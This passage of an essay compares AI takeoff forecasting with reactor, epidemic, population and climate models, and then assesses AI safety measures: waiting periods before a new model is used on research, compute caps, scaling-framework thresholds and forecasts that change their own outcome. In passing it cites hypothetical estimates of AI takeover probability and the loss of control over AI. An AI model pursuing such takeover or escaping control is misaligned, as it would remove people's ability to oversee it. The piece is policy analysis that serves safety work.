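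I think a wait is better compared to delayed neutrons than to a control rod. Like delayed neutrons, it lengthens the generation time without changing the strength of each round. A control rod lowers M, and enough rods stop the reaction. In Burtsev's model, adding 90 days to a three-month cycle halves the fastest rate at which gains can grow, but R is still 1.39. A rule that let fewer AI-made improvements into each new system would be closer to a control rod, because it would reduce χ.

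Reactor operators rely on delayed neutrons to control the chain reaction, which makes the comparison encouraging for a wait used as a safety measure. The comparison also suggests how a wait could fail. Some improvements don't require a new frontier model, so the wait doesn't delay them. For example, a laboratory that finds a cheaper way to run its existing models can use it the same day. If R is 1.39 and more than 72% of the gains bypass the wait, those gains have an R above 1 by themselves, and the loop no longer depends on the delayed ones.

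Nobody has measured the share of improvements that would bypass the wait. For uranium-235, by contrast, physicists know that 99.35% of neutrons are prompt, and they keep M low enough for the other 0.65% to matter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls it generous to assume that the wait would cover every small improvement. Even on that assumption, the wait delays full automation of AI research by only about two months in his simulations.

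### Epidemics

Burtsev took the term "reproduction number" from epidemiology, where R is the average number of people that one infected person infects. R₀ is its value when nobody is immune. As with neutrons, the speed of growth also depends on the generation time. If R is 2, new infections grow about a thousandfold in a month when the generation time is three days, but only fourfold when it is fifteen days.

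William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the standard simple model of epidemics in 1927. It divides people into the susceptible, the infected and the recovered, and assumes that everyone mixes evenly. When a share s of the population is still susceptible, each case infects R₀ × s others, so the epidemic starts to shrink once s falls below 1/R₀. Vaccinating a share 1 − 1/R₀ of people should therefore prevent outbreaks. For measles, with an R₀ usually put at 12 to 18, that share is 92% to 94%.

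People don't mix evenly, and no law of nature fixes how many others they meet. The epidemic model earned its reputation because modellers could test it repeatedly. Measles came back to English cities every year or two for decades while officials counted the cases each week, so modellers could estimate R₀ in one outbreak and test it on the next. They could also check the vaccination threshold, because measles disappears from places with high coverage and returns when coverage falls.

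COVID-19 was a harder test, with a new virus and models of every size. On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published results from a detailed simulation of individual people in households, schools and workplaces. If nobody did anything about the virus, the simulation gave about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. The group assumed an R₀ of 2.4 and a death rate of 0.9% among the infected. In the 1927 model, the share z of people who eventually catch a disease satisfies

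z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

With R₀ at 2.4, z is 88%. Multiplying that by 0.9% and by a population of 65 million gives about 515,000 deaths. Simulating households changed the total by about 1%. The group also wanted to know how much difference closing schools or isolating the sick at home would make, and it needed the simulation for that because the simple model contains no schools or homes.

A small model can also go badly wrong. In early April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle forecast about 60,000 American deaths by August, mainly by fitting a bell-shaped curve to deaths so far and to the pattern in places such as Wuhan. The count passed 60,000 before the end of April. The curve did not represent infection, and its shape meant that forecast deaths always fell as quickly as they had risen. In May the institute added a model of transmission.

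Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) later scored 27 American models on their forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths. A third of the models did no better than a naive baseline that carried the latest count forward. Errors were three to five times as large twenty weeks ahead as one week ahead. The most consistently accurate forecast combined dozens of models. Team size was a poor guide to accuracy. Youyang Gu, who worked alone with a standard transmission model and software that tuned its parameters, had one of the better records of 2020.

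No AI takeoff has happened yet, so models of takeoff cannot be fitted to past cases as epidemic models can. The nearest equivalents are estimates of r for chess programs, computer vision and language models, but people, rather than AI, did the research in all those cases. Even for a new virus, R₀ was easier to estimate. Within weeks of the first cases, published estimates ranged from about 1.4 to 6.5, all above 1, whereas estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 even with years of data.

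### The 1960 population equation

The population curve that von Foerster published in *Science* in 1960, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, has now reached the date in its title, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. If N is the number of people and t the year, the formula is

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The fitted singularity date of 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, with an uncertainty of five and a half years either way. 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. The curve follows the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with p at about 2.01, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. At the start of 1960, the time left until the singularity is 66.87 years. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of 2.8 billion.

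| Year | Formula, in billions | Actual, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

On the day itself about 8.3 billion people were alive.

The formula's population totals stayed accurate for a surprisingly long time. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin reported in *Science* that the population was slightly above the prediction. But the growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year. By 1980 it was about 1.8%, while the formula required 2.1%, and by 2020 it was 1%, while the formula required 14%. Anyone who compared only the totals would have seen nothing wrong until the 1990s. A forecaster who checks a takeoff curve against the level of AI capability, but not its growth rate, could miss a slowdown in the same way.

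Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that people cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming natural limits. Ord cites a later version of this argument by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), who found that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. Kremer's explanation is that a larger population has more ideas, which allow it to feed more people.

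The loop broke because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, better educated and more confident that their children would survive. The world average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1960s to about 2.3 in 2020, while food production per person rose. Ord mentions overcrowding as the textbook reason for a growth curve to flatten, but a modeller who had added an overcrowding term in 1960 would have predicted a slowdown for the wrong reason. The modeller could not have found the right reason in two thousand years of data, because prosperity had not lowered birth rates on a world scale before.

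Defenders of takeoff models can fairly answer that AI systems do not choose to have smaller families, as people did. A company with better software can run more copies, and one with more income can buy more chips, so the link between resources and population growth that failed for people looks stronger for machines. This is a good reason not to treat the failure of the 1960 formula as a refutation of every similar curve. But a different link in the takeoff loop could still fail, and people still decide how much of a company's computing power goes back into AI research.

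### Climate

Climate scientists have only one planet and can't rerun it, but they have something that demographers lack. The simplest climate model balances the sunlight that the Earth absorbs against the heat that it radiates:

S(1 − a)/4 = bT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight, 1,361 watts per square metre, and a (unrelated to Burtsev's a) is the fraction of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. The constant b, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, comes from laboratory physics. The equation gives a temperature T of 255 kelvin, or −18°C. The real surface averages about 15°C because the greenhouse effect, which the equation leaves out, warms it.

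A somewhat larger model represents the atmosphere as a single column of air. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used one in 1967 to calculate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 2.3°C. Larger models represent a dry atmosphere on a smooth globe, and the largest are full simulations with oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation.

In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), the climate scientist Isaac Held argued that the field needs models at several levels of complexity. A full simulation is almost as hard to understand as the climate itself. When two simulations disagree, the cause could be any of hundreds of details, and researchers can find it only by reproducing the disagreement in simpler models. Held compared this with biology, where researchers learn about people by studying bacteria, flies and mice. Those simpler organisms evolved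 naturally, but climate scientists have to build their simpler models, and Held wanted the field to settle on a few that everyone would study for years.

Takeoff modellers have the beginnings of such a hierarchy, from dA/dt = kA^p through Kwa's two equations to the AI Futures Model and *GATE*. The climate hierarchy works because its models share the same physics. All of them conserve energy, and carbon dioxide absorbs the same wavelengths in a one-column model as in a full simulation. No comparable law connects the takeoff models. Kwa's model comes closest to what Held wanted, since he made it by simplifying a larger one, but an error in the idea-production equation would affect both.

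Climate models are also tested against past climate. Modellers run simulations from the nineteenth century onwards and compare these hindcasts with the thermometer record. Hindcasts are weaker evidence than real forecasts, because modellers adjust uncertain parts of the models, such as clouds, partly to fit the same record. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen's group correctly predicted that the dust would cool the world by about half a degree. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched what happened, and the number rose to 14 after allowing for errors in the projected emissions and other outside influences. The same distinction between errors in a model and errors in its inputs matters for takeoff, where a forecast can be right about the feedback loop but wrong about investment in chips.

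### Pindyck's critique

Economists put a price on emissions using integrated assessment models, which combine a climate model with equations that convert warming into lost income. Robert Pindyck (2013), an economist at MIT, called these models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis".

Pindyck mainly criticised the damage function, the equation that turns warming into lost income. Economic theory doesn't determine its form, and nobody has observed a modern economy in a world five degrees warmer. Modellers pick a convenient curve and choose its numbers to give a plausible loss at two or three degrees. One curve like William Nordhaus's puts the loss at about 2% of output for three degrees of warming and 8% for six. In 2012 Martin Weitzman added a term that hardly matters at low temperatures, and got losses of 3% and 50% for the same warming. The world has warmed by little more than one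 degree, so observations can't show which curve is right. Pindyck also objected that the discount rate, which sets how much future losses count today, is largely the modeller's choice but has a huge effect on the answer. He thought the equations and computer code gave an impression of knowledge that the economists did not have.

Other economists reply that a government has to use some figure for the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, and that ignoring the harm sets the figure at zero. Pindyck accepts that a figure is necessary, but he would ask experts for the chance of a catastrophe and its rough cost instead of using the large model. That is still guesswork, but readers can see that it is. Titotal and the AI 2027 forecasters had much the same argument. I find Pindyck's case stronger than titotal's on one point, because the physics in the first half of an integrated assessment model makes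 the second half seem more credible than it is.

Takeoff models also combine measurable quantities with a much less certain step. Companies can count growth in computing power, and the falling cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score is at least measurable. But there is no theory for predicting from these what a system far better than any researcher could do, and there are no observations of comparable systems. That step therefore resembles the damage function in climate models much more than the physics.

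### What separates the cases

| | Known laws | Repeated trials | Stable parameters | Actors who react to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Yes | Many | Yes | Only the operators |
| Epidemics | Partly | Many outbreaks | Until behaviour or the germ changes | Yes, within days |
| World population | No | One history | No | Slowly |
| Climate physics | Mostly | One planet, with eruptions as tests | Mostly | Slowly, through emissions |
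| Climate damages | No | Few, all at low warming | Unknown | Slowly |
| AI takeoff | No | None yet | Unknown | Yes, within months |

A field can do without either established laws or repeated trials if it has the other. Epidemiologists have no law of human contact, but they have seen many outbreaks. Climate scientists can rely on physics even though they have only one planet to study. Takeoff modellers have neither laws nor trials, though they may be able to get some trials. Each new generation of AI models is another cycle of the feedback loop, and several companies are running the loop separately. If they recorded how long each cycle took and how much improvement it produced, forecasters could estimate R from early cycles and test the estimate on later ones, as epidemiologists did with measles. These trials would come from a period of partial automation, so they would provide little evidence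 about σ near the limits of current methods.

More data won't remove the problem in the last column. Unlike neutrons, people can respond to predictions about them, and people in Britain responded to the Imperial College report's forecast of 510,000 deaths. The government ordered a lockdown a week after the report, and the United Kingdom recorded fewer than half that many deaths over the next three years. Some critics took this as proof that the simulation was wrong, although the forecast assumed no change in behaviour, which the report called unlikely.

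AI companies react too. In September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing part in building the next generation, and that companies had to slow down. By the end of November Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. A forecast of rapid takeoff could also speed up development, because investors and rival governments who believe it would see great value in being first. Anthropic chose a much shorter delay than Amodei recommends for the industry, which The Straits Times attributes to investor pressure.

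People may change their behaviour in response to a forecast, so epidemiologists publish scenarios with explicit assumptions about behaviour and re-estimate R every week. Takeoff forecasters could already publish scenarios, giving one date for a world in which companies carry on as they are and another for a world in which they slow down. Without these, nobody will be able to tell whether a forecast was wrong or people changed the outcome by acting on it.

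## Using takeoff models to choose safety measures

A takeoff model can estimate the effect of a safety measure as well as predict a date. A forecaster who publishes one scenario in which companies carry on as they are and another in which they slow down has estimated how much slowing down would achieve. That estimate can be useful even if the predicted date is inaccurate.

### Dates and differences

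Predicted dates are sensitive to individual assumptions. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) took a variant of the AI Futures Model and changed how quickly AI learns to tell whether a good test result reflects real value. If this skill improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI in the model outperforms top experts at nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. If it improves by half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029.

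To estimate the effect of a safety measure, a modeller runs the model with and without it and subtracts one date from the other. An error that shifts both dates equally cancels out, but the estimate is wrong if the error differs between the runs. This happens when the model omits a factor that the measure changes, or one that determines how well the measure works.

Some safety decisions depend on when superintelligence is expected to arrive. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks it may well arrive by early 2028, and concludes that most people without technical skills who work on AI safety are pursuing plans that will produce results too late. He recommends pressing AI companies or the California government for a pause, or for much slower development, within six to twelve months. If the expected date were 20 months later, the shift that ronbodkin's change produces,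 many slower plans would be worth pursuing again.

### How a 60-day wait becomes a 126-day delay

Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and would let a regulator lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran both versions through the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In the model, the 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

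These delays are short, given that the rule applies to every new frontier model. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Suppose each new model takes 240 days of research at today's speed and doubles research speed once researchers can use it. The table gives the day each model is ready.

| New model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
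|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 2nd | 360 | 367 | 390 |
| 3rd | 420 | 434 | 480 |
| 4th | 450 | 471 | 540 |
| 5th | 465 | 493 | 570 |
| 6th | 472 | 507 | 600 |

With a 60-day wait, researchers work at the old speed for 60 days after the first new model is ready. With the new model they would have done twice as much, and making up the difference takes 30 days at the new speed. In general, a wait of w days costs

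w × (1 − 1/m)

where m is the factor by which the new model speeds up research. Towards the end of the 60-day column, new models are ready before the previous wait has ended. The waits overlap, and each costs less than the formula gives. This may be why Gould and Bostock's delay rises only 3.4-fold when the wait gets 4.3 times as long.

In the example, the sixth model arrives about 35 days later in one case and about 128 days later in the other. The close match with Gould and Bostock's figures is partly luck, since the inputs are round numbers. If each model speeds up research by only a quarter, the 60-day wait delays the sixth model by 60 days.

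The other extreme is to assume that no research happens during the wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström does this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) to give Anthropic's 14-day wait the benefit of the doubt. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer control its AI. Six waits of 14 days make 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half of that.

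Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months and the full automation of AI research by about two months. For the 14-day wait, the estimates are about four weeks and two weeks respectively. White-collar automation is delayed more because it comes later and the delays from successive waits add up, as they do down the columns of the table. Lifland's figures are consistent with Gould and Bostock's, but they are not independent confirmation because both sets come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

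### Why six weeks buys two or three days

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model to address safety and security concerns. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

The delay has so little effect in the model because other research continues. Anthropic can keep looking for better algorithms, and the postponed run can use whatever it finds. By the formula above, losing two or three days out of 42 means that having the new AI model six weeks earlier would have sped up research by only about 6%. The postponement also happens just once, before AI does most of the research, whereas a waiting period applies to each new AI model as takeoff speeds up.

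annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a waiting period that deliberately leaves training alone. A company could keep training a model but could not use it internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after giving an auditor a digital fingerprint of that version. Delaying the training itself would create an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that the company could apply all at once later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a restriction on training compute to cause rapid progress later: the restriction ends suddenly or companies evade it, and progress can largely catch up to where it would have been. Both seem likely for a six-week postponement during which research continues.

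A 14-day rule that lasts throughout takeoff therefore delays AI much more than a single six-week postponement of training. This ranking is more reliable than either estimate, because only an error of at least a factor of five that affected just one of the two measures would reverse it. But the ranking depends on Anthropic keeping the rule. If Anthropic dropped it after one model, and that model sped up research by only 6%, the wait would delay AI by less than a day.

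Delay is also an incomplete measure of benefit. Six weeks spent improving security could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later as a result. The takeoff model doesn't cover what the company does with the time.

### What the estimates assume

Lifland's estimate for the longer wait assumes that the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could double the speed of its research without having to wait by releasing ten improvements that are each too small to count. annawang's version closes this gap by comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait, so small gains add up.

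The result also depends on when the 60 days begin. AdamYedidia (2026) reports in *Dwarkesh on public model release* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants them to begin only when the company releases the model to the public. He argues that using a model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it, so a company that isn't confident enough to release a model shouldn't use it to build the next one. His version would lengthen the delay by however long the company takes to release the model, and the estimates above don't include that extra time.

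What rivals do may matter most. Suppose a wait delays the leading company by 126 days, but the second-place company is 30 days behind and doesn't wait. The first superintelligence then arrives only 30 days later than it would have, and a less cautious company builds it. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* partly answers this concern by arguing that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less advanced models and algorithms to copy or steal.

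Gould and Bostock mainly object that the delay is too short. Amodei had argued that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but they estimate that the proposed wait would provide about four months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate.

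People can draw different conclusions from the same 126 days. Someone who thinks a few months of extra safety work is valuable has a reason to adopt the wait, while someone who thinks making AI safe will take a decade has a reason to ask for something much stronger. The takeoff model can't show how long that work will take.

### Measures that depend on what the model leaves out

The main alternative to waiting is to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. In one version from the AI Futures Project, companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and they would have to publish the results of that research. That would leave at most 5% for improving their models.

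Two of the project's modellers, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), judge in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that caps on AI R&D compute are about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. Caps slow progress immediately, while waiting periods matter more as AI takes over the research, so they would ideally combine the two. They think the two are close enough that political feasibility should decide between them. The model gives little guidance on which is better, because a modest error could reverse the ranking.

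Another known source of such an error is uncertainty about whether extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If they can, a cap slows progress much less, but Whitfill and Wu's evidence on this is mixed. The uncertainty affects a cap much more than a wait, so it doesn't cancel out when one result is subtracted from the other.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) shows how an assumption can determine a model's result. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of time horizons. The model assumes that better algorithms come from computing power spent on experiments, which excludes a software-only singularity. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable. If AI researchers could keep speeding up software progress with a fixed stock of chips, the same restriction on computing power would slow progress much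 less.

A simplification that hardly affects a takeoff model's forecast can still distort a comparison of safety measures. Several takeoff models, including versions of the AI Futures Model, calculate effective compute by multiplying all the computing power ever spent on training by today's software efficiency. This does little harm while both grow steadily. But suppose a law cuts a company's computing power to a tenth. If the modeller divides the whole total by ten, the company's existing AI becomes much less capable overnight, which wouldn't happen in reality. If the modeller cuts only what the company adds from then on, each new algorithm still improves training runs that finished years ago, so the model underestimates the law's effect. The modeller has to change the equation to estimate that effect properly.

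### Thresholds on the speed of research

Takeoff models also influence the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves and publish. These frameworks define levels of AI ability that require stronger precautions, and some of these levels depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies revise the frameworks often, but the versions in force during 2025 set this kind of threshold in several ways.

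OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its highest level of self-improvement at an AI that is a superhuman research scientist, or one that produces new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months in a row. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set its threshold at two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. It estimated that pace at about a 35-fold rise in effective compute each year, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold rise in one year. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave no number and referred to progress substantially faster than the historical rate.

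A company can check thresholds like these without choosing a takeoff model, but how much warning they give depends on the model. In Chan and colleagues' equation, the singularity comes 19 months after AI takes over the research. Progress is twice as fast as at the start with 9.5 months left, and five times as fast with 3.8 months left. A company that waited three more months to confirm the fivefold speed would be progressing about 24 times as fast as at the start. If the growth exponent p is below 1, the speed-up fades by itself, and a threshold of two may be as good a place to act as five. OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning because it can be met before progress accelerates.

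The baseline also matters. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but that doesn't mean the company has crossed a threshold of two years of progress in one year. METR used a capability index to compare the past year with 2024 and 2025, whereas the threshold was based on effective compute and an earlier period.

In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer a legal limit on risk itself. In its hypothetical example, getting from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms experts at almost everything would take 1.5 years at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an AI takeover. Regulation could reduce this chance to about 40%. With three leading companies, the project suggests a limit of roughly 1% per company per month. At that rate, the total risk reaches 40% after about 17 months, but if takeoff lasted three years, the same limit would allow a total risk of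 67%. Choosing a monthly limit therefore involves an implicit assumption about takeoff speed.

Ord proposes that companies report their generation times, which would help show how much a wait could slow them down. If a generation takes 90 days, a 14-day wait lengthens it by at most 16%. If it takes a week, the same wait could triple it. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Some of this information is starting to appear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's use of AI agents, how its researchers spend their time, the number of experiments they run, and a capability index. None of these is a generation time, though a company could calculate one from records it already keeps.

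### Plans that don't depend on a model

titotal's advice was to avoid depending on any such model and to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan recommend something similar in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect rapid gains in AI's abilities and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They think the speed at which people and organisations adapt will do more to determine AI's effects. They therefore favour reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they regard as the most neglected protection against AI risks.

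This approach has an advantage over a plan built around one date. Stronger computer security, for example, is useful whether takeoff lasts one year or twenty, and work on it can start before anyone estimates p.

But as the AI 2027 forecasters replied to titotal, a robust plan has to survive a fast takeoff. Reforming an institution may take five years, which is too slow if Jurkovic is right about 2028. An immediate pause would be costly and possibly unnecessary if AI will take decades to transform the economy. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that much of the remaining disagreement about AI policy comes from different assumptions about takeoff speed. Many of the less worried people now expect human-level AI within a few years but think it will then change the physical world slowly. A plan they consider robust may not account for the fast takeoff that worries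 others.

It is better to choose a measure that works across a stated range of takeoff speeds. The AI Futures Project argues this for its own version of a waiting period, which would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The rule has more effect if takeoff is fast, so people who doubt a fast takeoff should expect it to slow research only a little. In the 60-day example, the wait makes the path to the sixth model 27% longer if each model doubles research speed, but only 7% longer if each model increases it by a quarter. Takeoff models are useful for checking whether a measure works across the range or only at one end of it.

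### Forecasts that change what they predict

Like the Imperial College forecast of COVID-19 deaths, a takeoff forecast can prompt people to prevent what it predicts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If companies pause because of this warning, the prediction will fail, as Christiano would want.

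In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can allow for people's reactions and still come true, provided that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in behaviour. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 12 months if nobody reacted, but companies delay it by half a month for every month that the published forecast falls below 24. If forecasters publish 12 months, companies delay it by 6 months and it arrives in 18. If they publish 16 months, companies delay it by 4 months and it arrives in 16, as forecast.

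When reactions are sudden, there may be no forecast that stays correct once people react to it. Suppose a government imposes a one-year pause only if the forecast is below 15 months. Any forecast below 15 months leads to an arrival in 24 months, and any forecast of 15 months or more leads to an arrival in 12, so every possible forecast is wrong. Takeoff may be closer to this case, since a pause is usually a single decision by a government or a handful of companies.

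Comparing actions largely avoids the problem. The statement that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days already specifies what companies do, so it doesn't become false when they adopt the wait. The estimate can still influence decisions, though. If the estimated delay is short, a company may conclude that it would lose little by waiting, or a legislator may conclude that the wait would achieve too little to be worth requiring.

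Anthropic's experiment could also provide evidence that doesn't depend on how people react to forecasts. During each 14-day wait, the company could give similar research tasks to the old model and, as part of its safety testing, to the new one, and measure how much the new one speeds up the work. This would directly estimate m, the number that mainly determines how much is lost by waiting.
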